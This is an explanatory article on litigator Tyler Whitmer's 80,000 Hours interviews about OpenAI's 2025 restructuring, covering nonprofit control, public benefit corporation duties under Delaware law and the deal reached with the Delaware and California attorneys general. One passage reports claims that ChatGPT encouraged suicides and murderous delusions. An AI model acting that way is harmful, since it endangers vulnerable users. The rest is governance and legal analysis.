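# Tyler Whitmer on the 80,000 Hours Podcast about OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

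## How OpenAI was governed before May 2025

Tyler Whitmer is a litigator who spent many years as a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later founded the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In 2025 he gave two interviews to the 80,000 Hours Podcast about the restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the first, *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, recorded on 13 May, he argued that OpenAI's promise a week earlier to keep its business under the control of its nonprofit might mean little in law. In the second, from November, he assessed the deal that the attorneys general of Delaware and California had accepted. The interviews are among the fullest public explanations of the legal issues. Whitmer was also involved in the dispute, as a co-writer of the Not for Private Gain letters, which urged both attorneys general to intervene.

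Whitmer compares the structure OpenAI had with the one it wanted, so his argument makes sense only to readers who know the older structure.

### A charity in charge of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others set up OpenAI in Delaware in December 2015 as a charity with no shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes its certificate of incorporation, the public founding document, which since April 2020 has given its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not "the private gain of any person". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It calls its charitable purpose its mission, and building AGI is one way to pursue it. Brockman made the same point in 2019, when he said that OpenAI's goal was not to be the one to build AGI.

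OpenAI (2024) reported that it had raised $137 million in cash as a pure charity, far short of the 2019 estimate that AGI would require about $10 billion. Investors would not supply that much without a prospect of profit. So in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new for-profit company beneath the charity and called it a "capped-profit" company.

The new company began as a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business while limited partners put in money or work and share the proceeds. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. The partnership later gave way to a group of limited liability companies (LLCs), but the organization chart that the law professor Jones reproduces in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* shows that the chain of command stayed much the same. A board of directors controlled the nonprofit, which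 wholly owned a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC. That company controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit business in which Microsoft held a minority economic interest. An investor could hold a large claim on profits without any right to choose the manager.

An LLC suited this design because Delaware law lets its members write most of their own rules in an operating agreement, a private contract that can set who manages the company and what duties the managers owe, and to whom. OpenAI never published its operating agreement, but it quoted one clause on its website, which the May 2025 follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) reproduces. The clause gives the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of the principles by which it pursues the mission, "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Nearly identical language appears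 on the cover of the agreement for Aestas, LLC (2023), a related company through which employees held their interests, next to a warning that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. OpenAI also reported in the nonprofit's 2021 tax filing that the partnership's terms gave charitable purposes priority over maximizing profits for the other participants.

That is decent evidence that the mission ranked above money, but much weaker evidence of the nonprofit's specific powers as manager, which remained private. Anyone comparing this structure with a later one, including Whitmer, has to rely partly on OpenAI's own descriptions of those powers.

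One principle in OpenAI's Charter comes up repeatedly in the dispute. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. An ordinary company could not easily make this commitment, because keeping it might wipe out its shareholders' investment. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in 2019, writing that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if investors got little or nothing.

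Under the profit caps, each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, and everything above it went to the nonprofit. The maximum for the first round was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Caps this high would limit investors' returns only if the company became enormously valuable, so the nonprofit's financial stake was mainly a claim on that outcome. OpenAI had this outcome in mind, since it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

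OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the business, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology were to end once the board determined that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025).

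Some of this was a matter of tax law as well as principle. As Jones explains, since 1998 the US tax authorities have let a charity share profits with private investors in a joint venture, but only if the venture's terms leave the charity free to put public benefit first. If the nonprofit had handed control to its investors while staying in the partnership, it could have lost its tax exemption.

It is less clear how much the legal power mattered in practice. The board used it publicly once, in November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman, and he soon returned to the job. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers argued that the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever" from the episode, with a larger board and better conflict-of-interest rules. A less generous reading is that the directors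 had the right to remove Altman but could not keep him out.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

Shareholders who think directors are neglecting their interests can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to serve (in OpenAI's case, everyone) are too many and scattered to police it. American states give that job to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer.

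The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which the Not for Private Gain letters rely on heavily. The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". This is a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act for the benefit of particular people or a particular purpose. The court left it to the attorney general to protect the beneficiaries. It also held that any action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals is outside the corporation's legal powers. Approval by directors with no personal interest in a transaction does not make it valid if it clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets.

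Delaware had authority over the nonprofit because it is incorporated there. California had authority because the charitable assets are in the state, and a California statute gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. OpenAI (2017) had registered with California as a charity. In January 2024 the advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether he should seek to dissolve the nonprofit.

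Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, had authority over OpenAI's business only through the nonprofit. The nonprofit, a charity, managed the LLC, so its directors had to answer for business decisions such as whether to release a model. The signatories of the April letter therefore treated any loss of the nonprofit's control as a loss of public oversight.

The extent of the attorneys general's authority over OpenAI was not settled. In May 2025, OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that it saw no benefit in arguing over the scope of his office's powers, or over whether California or Delaware law applied, while the two sides were cooperating. The attorneys general ended their review in October 2025 with negotiated agreements, so no court ruled on those points during the review.

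### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), as its rival Anthropic already was. A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary shares that names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Under section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit.

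OpenAI meant to write its mission into the PBC as the public benefit. The mission outranked profit by contract in the LLC, but a PBC's directors weigh it against profit unless the certificate provides otherwise. Control also changes, because a manager runs an LLC directly, while a corporation's shareholders elect a board to run the company. Whitmer acknowledged on the podcast that the PBC is better for outsiders in one respect, since its certificate is public and the LLC's operating agreement was not.

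When someone asked Brockman in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a PBC, he said it needed to "custom-write rules", such as a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

Under the December plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for PBC shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff to fund work in health care, education and science. It would have had at most a minority shareholder's power over the company it used to manage. Not For Private Gain later described the proposal as a typical PBC alongside an entirely separate philanthropic body, with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI emphasized that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history.

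OpenAI's stated reason for restructuring was that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in money at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also said the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Its lawyers later told Bonta that GPT-3, the 2020 language model, had used more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years before, and that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta as much as $65 billion. They added that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. The largest sum at issue was a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter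 to California AG* that OpenAI could collect the full amount only if it restructured by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's need for capital is hard to dispute, but it does not obviously lead to the plan. Investors disliked the unfamiliar caps on returns, which is a reason to remove them, but removing the nonprofit's control is a separate step.

### The April 2025 letter

Opponents raised that gap in an open letter to Jennings and Bonta, dated 17 April 2025 and published on 23 April. Whitmer signed it with Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and Nathan Calvin and Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI. The more than 30 signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell, and several professors of corporate law. One of the professors, Michael Dorff of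 UCLA, has written a book on how to become a public benefit corporation, so not every signatory was hostile to the form.

The signatories named six safeguards that existed under the current structure and gave their view of what the December plan would do to each.

| Safeguard | Under the December 2024 plan, according to the signatories |
|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the mission | No longer |
| Leaders owe a fiduciary duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce | No longer |
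| Profit caps, with everything above them going to the nonprofit | Reportedly gone |
| A majority-independent board | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not by default |
| The stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown |

These entries rest on different kinds of evidence. The first two follow from Delaware law once an ordinary PBC, rather than the nonprofit, runs the business. The entry on profit caps relied on press reports that recent investments depended on removing the caps. Fortune (2024) had likewise expected a more traditional structure to change the limits on returns and investors' exclusion from AGI. The two unknowns mean only that OpenAI had not commented. Most of the safeguards are ones Altman described in his 2023 testimony, in which he told senators that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. The signatories wanted the attorneys general to ask him what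 had changed.

Two weeks earlier, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had petitioned Bonta with a focus on whether the nonprofit would get fair value for what it gave up. Whitmer and his co-signatories held that no price could be fair, because the nonprofit exists to see that AGI goes well and could not buy comparable influence over AGI anywhere else. They compared the situation to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The nonprofit gave away only about $2.6 million in its 2023 fiscal year, and its control of OpenAI was far more important than its grant-making.

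The signatories accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests and of breaking a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. They saw that this was awkward for their argument, because all of it had happened under the structure they were defending. They answered that if OpenAI breaks a commitment, the attorneys general can enforce it, but without the commitment those officials would have nothing to enforce. This is legally sound, but it depends heavily on two public offices being willing to use their powers.

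An OpenAI spokesperson replied to Goldman that the changes would strengthen the nonprofit, and that OpenAI's PBC would resemble Anthropic's, except that Anthropic's does not support a nonprofit. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, its lawyers assured Bonta that a PBC under nonprofit control could attract the capital and talent it needed, suggesting that investors did not require an end to that control.

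## What Whitmer argued in May 2025

### The promise of 5 May

On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. The LLC would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would be a "large shareholder" in it. Everyone would hold ordinary stock, so the profit caps would end. Altman wrote to employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong companies.

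Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was "reversing course". Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

OpenAI did not define "control". It did not say whether the nonprofit would hold most of the votes, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had yet to decide whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors or executives. OpenAI also did not say what would happen to the Charter or to the nonprofit's claim on any AGI the company built.

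80,000 Hours recorded Whitmer's interview with host Rob Wiblin on 13 May and published it on 15 May, along with a follow-up letter to Jennings and Bonta. Whitmer wrote the letter with Hedley, Calvin, Dorff and Vivian Dong, a colleague at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Reuters' *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* (2025) dates the letter to 12 May.

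Because OpenAI had published so little, Not For Private Gain (2025) assessed the plan's default form, a PBC with Delaware law's standard terms and no special terms beyond any OpenAI had promised. Much of the argument depends on this assumption. Wiblin defended it on the podcast by saying OpenAI had never indicated it would add such terms, and that investors with billions at stake would prefer it not to. Under this assumption, the announcement changed little in the April letter's list of six safeguards. The mission's priority over profit and the enforceable duty to the mission went from "no" to "no by default", and the profit caps went from reportedly gone to definitely gone.

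### Three objections

Whitmer objected first to the change in directors' duties. The LLC had to put the mission first, but a PBC's directors must balance it against shareholders' financial interests, among others, even if the PBC adopts the nonprofit's mission word for word. This duty applies to every director, including one the nonprofit picked for her devotion to the mission. If she put profit first, the nonprofit might dismiss her, but her successor would face the same facts under the same duty and might decide the same way.

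Wiblin added that directors who simply followed the nonprofit's wishes would risk a lawsuit from investors. Whitmer agreed that this was true of an "off-the-rack" PBC, but said a different certificate of incorporation could change it.

Whitmer next objected that the nonprofit would lose direct control. It had its "hand on the lever" as manager of the LLC, but as a shareholder of the PBC it would only choose the directors who ran the company. The follow-up letter supports this with *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff*, a 2005 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The court observed that corporate law lets shareholders elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions that the directors propose. Even a majority of the votes does not by itself amount to active control. Whitmer considered the right to hire and fire directors the least that "control" could mean, and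 said he would be shocked if OpenAI offered less.

The third objection, about enforcement, follows from the loss of direct control. The attorneys general can act on the business only through the nonprofit, so they can only make the nonprofit use powers it already has. If the nonprofit can only vote on directors, they can intervene only in how it votes. Unless a PBC commits a crime, only its shareholders can hold it accountable for neglecting its mission.

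Whitmer expected shareholders to do little to enforce the mission, since most of them would gain more from profit than from the mission. The nonprofit could sue as a shareholder itself, but Delaware courts largely defer to a board's decisions under the business judgment rule. He pointed out that no shareholder had won a reported case to enforce a PBC's public benefit in the decade or so since Delaware created the form.

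That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that courts gave no direct guidance on PBCs until July 2026, so shareholders had barely tested the law. Still, a right that nobody had successfully used was a poor substitute for supervision by two attorneys general, whose discussions with OpenAI had just helped change its plans.

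### An unsafe model about to be released

Whitmer illustrated the difference with a model that appears unsafe and is about to go on sale.

Under the LLC, the nonprofit's board could order the business to stop the release and wouldn't have to persuade another board. If the nonprofit's directors did nothing, the attorneys general could take them to court for neglecting their duty to the mission.

Under a standard PBC, the PBC's board would make the decision. The nonprofit could urge that board to wait and, if it had the power, replace directors who refused. But the new directors would also have to weigh shareholders' interests when deciding on the release, and by then the model might already be out. The nonprofit could sue afterwards, but such cases can take years. Wiblin imagined it winning a ruling after three years that the business should give the public interest somewhat more weight. Whitmer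 argued that a lawsuit after the fact may be useless if the harm can't be undone.

The gap would be narrower if the PBC's directors expected to lose their seats for defying the nonprofit. Wiblin had raised a similar point a week earlier in *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA. He said that owners seldom intervene in particular business decisions and usually get their way by threatening to remove the chief executive, so the nonprofit might be giving up a power it never used. Chan Loui replied that she hoped the nonprofit would ask for control over particular safety decisions.

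Her answer fits Whitmer's example better. A threat of dismissal works on directors who value their seats, but it may not if they believe the model is safe enough or the release is only days away. In either structure, the nonprofit can act only if someone tells it about the danger in time.

### Does Delaware law forbid putting the mission first?

In its introduction to the episode, 80,000 Hours went further than Whitmer did, writing that PBC directors by default "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits", even if they and the controlling shareholder want to. In the follow-up letter, Whitmer and his co-writers argued only that directors "might" conclude that their duty required them to favour profit.

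The statute supports the cautious version. Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to balance the same three interests as section 362(a) and does not rank or weight them.

Section 365(b) limits how closely a court will examine the result. Directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance properly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Certificates commonly shield directors from paying damages for lesser failings, so such a director would often owe none.

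Suppose the PBC's directors study the safety evidence, estimate how much revenue a delay would cost, and postpone the model for six months. If they have no conflict of interest, a court would very probably let that decision stand, even though it puts the public benefit ahead of profit. So the claim in the episode's introduction is wrong as a general statement of the law. The default rules do stop directors from adopting a policy of ignoring shareholders' financial interests altogether, because directors must balance those interests with the public benefit.

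The first court decision on the subject supports the same conclusion. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors accepted a deal with two of its lenders that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, complaining that the committee had not searched thoroughly for a better offer.

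The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price for shareholders when they sell control. On 29 July 2026, Cook (2026) held in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because such a duty would contradict the requirement to balance. He read the "sound judgment" condition as a test for waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets practically nothing in return, and he dismissed the case before trial. Greco and Guarnera (2026) conclude in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that section 365(b) works as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

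The decision does not directly test Whitmer's example, because nobody accused MPower's directors of sacrificing profit to the mission and the shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. Cook also left open whether courts should examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its other decisions. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), which had represented OpenAI in its correspondence with Bonta, welcomed the ruling but warned that choosing the PBC form is "not a free pass" and that directors should keep a clear record of the interests they considered.

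The same protection would cover a board that studied the same safety evidence and released the model anyway. Under section 365(b), directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, which in OpenAI's case would be everyone. PBC directors may therefore put safety first, but the statute rarely requires them to. Whitmer's main complaint still holds, because the default rules would not make the mission's priority "legally enforceable".

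Wiblin's worry about investors' lawsuits is also much weaker, because the deference that would probably defeat a suit by the nonprofit would probably defeat one by investors too. And the choice of directors matters more than the first objection implies. If the law leaves the balance largely to directors' judgment, replacing a director who gives safety little weight with one who gives it a great deal could well change the decision.

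### What Whitmer wanted instead

Whitmer and his co-writers asked the attorneys general to insist on two things. The first was a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation giving directors and officers a primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of all other interests. The clause would carry over the priority in the LLC's operating agreement. It would also be public, so no investor could later claim to be surprised by commitments such as stop-and-assist.

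On the podcast, Whitmer was less sure that such a clause could be absolute, because a certificate cannot contradict Delaware law, which requires some balancing. He suggested putting "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission, especially in critical decisions such as whether a frontier model is safe to release. He acknowledged that courts had given little guidance on how far a certificate could go, and that shareholders might challenge it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) reports that the final deal adopted a mission-first duty for safety and security decisions.

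The second request was for a way to enforce that duty, and the letter offers two options. OpenAI could give the nonprofit contractual powers at least equal to those in the LLC agreement, including the power to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives, and protect those powers from later amendment or dilution. The attorneys general would then keep their influence over the business, because the nonprofit they supervise could still direct it. Alternatively, the certificate could appoint an outside enforcer. Whitmer said it would need to be independent of OpenAI, motivated to protect the public, and well enough funded to take on one of the world's largest companies. He preferred to keep the attorneys general in that role because they already met these conditions.

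The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive under the LLC, but in a corporation this normally falls to the company's own board. The nonprofit would keep that power only if it were written into the PBC's governing documents.

Outsiders could not check whether any new set of powers matched the old one, because the LLC agreement was secret. Whitmer thought OpenAI had a strong ethical reason to publish the agreement, but doubted that the attorneys general could force it to. He expected the agreement to become public as evidence if Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial.

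Whitmer thought the attorneys general had much more power over the price of the lost profit caps, since protecting charitable assets is part of their job. The caps had promised the nonprofit nearly everything above a very high threshold, whereas ordinary stock would give it the same percentage of the company's value however large the company became. Compensating the nonprofit fairly would mean estimating the present value of profits that might never exist, and he had never seen OpenAI publish such an analysis. He was more reluctant to price the nonprofit's claim on AGI, and wanted the new structure to recreate that right as far as possible.

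As Whitmer understood the law, OpenAI did not need the attorneys general to approve the restructuring in advance. Their leverage came from their ability to sue. Jennings had already told a court that she could seek an order to stop the deal, so OpenAI had good reason to agree on the terms with her first.

Wiblin originally said in the recording that OpenAI's business created the Charter and might easily change it. In a later correction from 80,000 Hours, he explained that the nonprofit established the Charter and that only the nonprofit can change it. This strengthens Whitmer's case for putting the Charter in the certificate. The Charter already had legal force through the LLC agreement, but would lose it if OpenAI replaced the agreement without carrying the clause over.

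### OpenAI's case

On the day the episode came out, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter, which the newsletter Obsolete later obtained and published. The lawyers were responding to the April petition from California nonprofits, but they addressed several of Whitmer's questions.

The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would have the "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". It would also have to consent to significant decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale of the company. They rejected the petitioners' word "conversion" because the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit and only the business beneath it would change form. They compared the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the maker of the Firefox browser.

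These commitments removed the doubt about whether the nonprofit could dismiss directors, and they met Whitmer's minimum requirement for "control". But the lawyers agreed with his premise about directors' duties, telling Bonta that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. They presented this as a strength, because it would make the company accountable to investors while the nonprofit kept it faithful to the mission. They did not promise that the mission would take priority, and they did not mention a right to stop the release of a model or to dismiss the chief executive.

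OpenAI's broader argument was that the old structure also endangered the mission. Its lawyers warned that if OpenAI could not raise money as easily as its rivals, AGI might end up with a few companies with no charitable purpose. On this view, fully controlling a company that falls behind does little for humanity. This is a serious argument for issuing ordinary stock and removing the profit caps. It is a weaker argument against a mission-first duty limited to safety, unless investors would refuse to fund a company with that duty, which the lawyers did not claim.

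They also dismissed the petitioners' demand for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, arguing that control was not changing hands. Whitmer's concern about the profit caps does not depend on a change of control, because the nonprofit was giving up a financial right either way. OpenAI had also said that independent advisers would help set the size of the nonprofit's stake.

### Rose Chan Loui's reading

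Chan Loui spoke to Wiblin on 6 May, the day after the announcement, and was more hopeful than Whitmer. She thought it a "big deal" that OpenAI had recommitted to nonprofit control, since the December plan would have turned the nonprofit into a typical corporate foundation. But she too wanted to know what would back up that commitment. She noticed that OpenAI had called the nonprofit a "large" shareholder but never the largest, and inferred that it would not hold a majority of the stock.

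This worried Whitmer less than it might have, because votes and vetoes need not follow share ownership. OpenAI could give investors ordinary stock and still sign a contract that let the nonprofit block or delay a dangerous model. Whitmer thought investors should accept such a contract, since the nonprofit would have no reason to interfere with most products. Whitmer was also willing to give up the profit caps if the nonprofit got enough in return, above all control over how OpenAI develops AI.

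A veto would deal with the unsafe model in Whitmer's example more directly than a new duty for the PBC's directors. The nonprofit's board would make the final decision under its own duty to the mission, without having to persuade or replace the PBC's directors. The attorneys general could also hold the board responsible for failing to act. But a veto can only block decisions. Whitmer wanted the duty in the certificate as well because a veto would not make the PBC's directors put the mission first when they set budgets, choose research or decide how much to spend on safety.

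Chan Loui suspected that OpenAI would never carry out the stop-and-assist commitment. She also wanted a stricter definition of an independent director, because OpenAI's rule counted only direct ownership of shares and not, for instance, a stake in one of its business partners. She and Whitmer agreed that the attorneys general would have the most influence before the restructuring went through, while they could still make their consent depend on its terms.

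## The deal with the attorneys general and what the nonprofit kept or gave up

### A year of talks

Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its December plan, because the press was reporting that a restructuring was coming. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she wanted the mission to outrank the PBC's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control of the PBC, and the nonprofit to get a fair deal in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. Around the turn of the year she filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to tell the court she was watching. Her office worked alongside Bonta's and hired outside lawyers and its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company.

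As Whitmer had said in May, OpenAI did not legally need anyone's approval in advance, so the two officials' leverage was the threat of a lawsuit. That threat was stronger because a lawsuit could run past the end of 2025, SoftBank's deadline for the restructuring, even if OpenAI eventually won.

OpenAI also had some leverage. Its executives told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if the restructuring failed, according to Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. Altman later wrote that, two weeks before the deal, he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

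The size of the nonprofit's stake was also in dispute. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business. It argued that the whole enterprise had been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board. They called the recent deaths unacceptable and said that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". In other words, they thought the charity's duty covered the safety of a consumer product as well as the dangers of AGI. On 27 October OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in mental health crises.

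The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) has the same date. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day. Delaware accepted the PBC's 30-page certificate of incorporation at 8:07 that morning, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

Neither attorney general formally approved the restructuring. Bonta agreed not to object, provided that OpenAI had told him everything material and that the financial terms were fair to the nonprofit. He waived none of his rights. The two states' conditions are nearly identical, except that California also got a promise to keep both headquarters in the state. California's document is a signed contract that can be ended only if both parties agree, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's is a statement of the conditions on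 which Jennings would not object. Whitmer thought either attorney general could sue if OpenAI broke the terms.

### The outcome beside the two earlier structures

Whitmer went through the terms in a second interview with Wiblin, recorded on 4 November 2025 and published on 11 November as 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*. Wiblin said OpenAI had left most of the concessions in them out of its own announcement. Whitmer relied on a comparison that he, Hedley, Dong and Calvin had just published through Not For Private Gain, and the table below largely follows it.

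| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Direct management | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints PBC directors, shares the right to remove them, and can halt releases |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Through the nonprofit's management | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the two agreements |
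| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not required | Required |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept in the Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% (2023 press report), plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" |

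### Safety and security

Whitmer thought the rule on safety and security was probably the most important concession. When deciding those issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the nonprofit's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The certificate also makes that mission the PBC's public benefit.

In May, Whitmer had asked for a clause like this covering every decision, though he was unsure that Delaware law would allow it. The California agreement describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of a company unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. That is a plausible legal basis, though no court had ruled on whether it works for a PBC. The clause covers only safety and security, so directors still balance the mission against shareholders' interests on everything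 else, including pricing, hiring and lobbying. Whitmer called this gap a problem, and his coalition singled out lobbying as an area where profit and the mission could conflict.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The California agreement does not define the term, but the term includes all actions and decisions of the Safety and Security Committee. Whitmer thought one could at least argue that the committee can decide for itself what falls within its remit.

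The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. When the deal closed, its four members were Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, who chaired it; Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

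Whitmer gives the example of an unsafe model about to go on sale. The committee can now stop the release itself. If it does nothing, the attorneys general can take the nonprofit's directors to court for neglecting their duty to the mission. Whitmer got most of what he wanted on this point.

It is less clear whether the committee could also block the training of a dangerous model, though Wiblin guessed that it could. The agreement lets the committee oversee "model development and deployment", but it expressly mentions halting only a release. A resolution of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's full powers. OpenAI had not published the resolution, and Whitmer wanted it to do so. The new approval right is to be "consistent with current practice" before the deal. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) still wrote that the committee "supposedly" had an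 effective approval right.

The terms on resources are firmer. The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, research, models and other services it reasonably needs for the mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Whitmer thought the committee could use this to borrow PBC employees and computing power for its own reviews. Kolter cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

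### Appointing and removing directors

The nonprofit's Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but so can the PBC's shareholders, by a two-thirds vote. Obsolete reported on the day of the deal that the nonprofit alone could do both, but both states officially describe only the power to appoint as "sole".

Wiblin worried that investors might dismiss every director who took the mission seriously as fast as the nonprofit could appoint them. That would be very hard. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the investors would need 66.7% of all shares, which is about 90% of the shares the nonprofit does not own. Microsoft's $135 billion stake is about 27% of a company valued at $500 billion, so nobody could remove a director over the nonprofit's objection without Microsoft's votes.

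Even then, outside shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With eight directors, that is two a year, and the nonprofit would choose their replacements. Whitmer suspected that Microsoft had negotiated this provision and thought it "shouldn't be a headline".

The protection would weaken if the nonprofit's stake shrank. At 15%, about 78% of the other shares would be enough to overcome it. Most new stock that carries a vote on directors needs the nonprofit's approval, but one class of common stock issued in acquisitions is exempt.

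Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and his colleague Reiter look at the same arrangement from the investors' side in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). They write that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can dismiss the people who guard its mission, but that OpenAI's investors have no such "kill switch" over the nonprofit's directors. Fried and Reiter consider this dangerous, because people who answer to nobody could harm both the investors and the mission. Their account also suggests that the shareholders' right to remove directors is modest, since it covers the PBC's directors but not the people who appoint them.

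Besides its veto over new shares, the nonprofit must give written consent before the PBC can change its stated public benefit, sell the company or its material assets, or amend the certificate in ways that particularly harm the Class N shares. Whitmer had asked in May for the nonprofit's powers to be protected from later amendment, and these vetoes largely meet that request. But the nonprofit has control only as long as it keeps the Class N shares, and its board may give them up.

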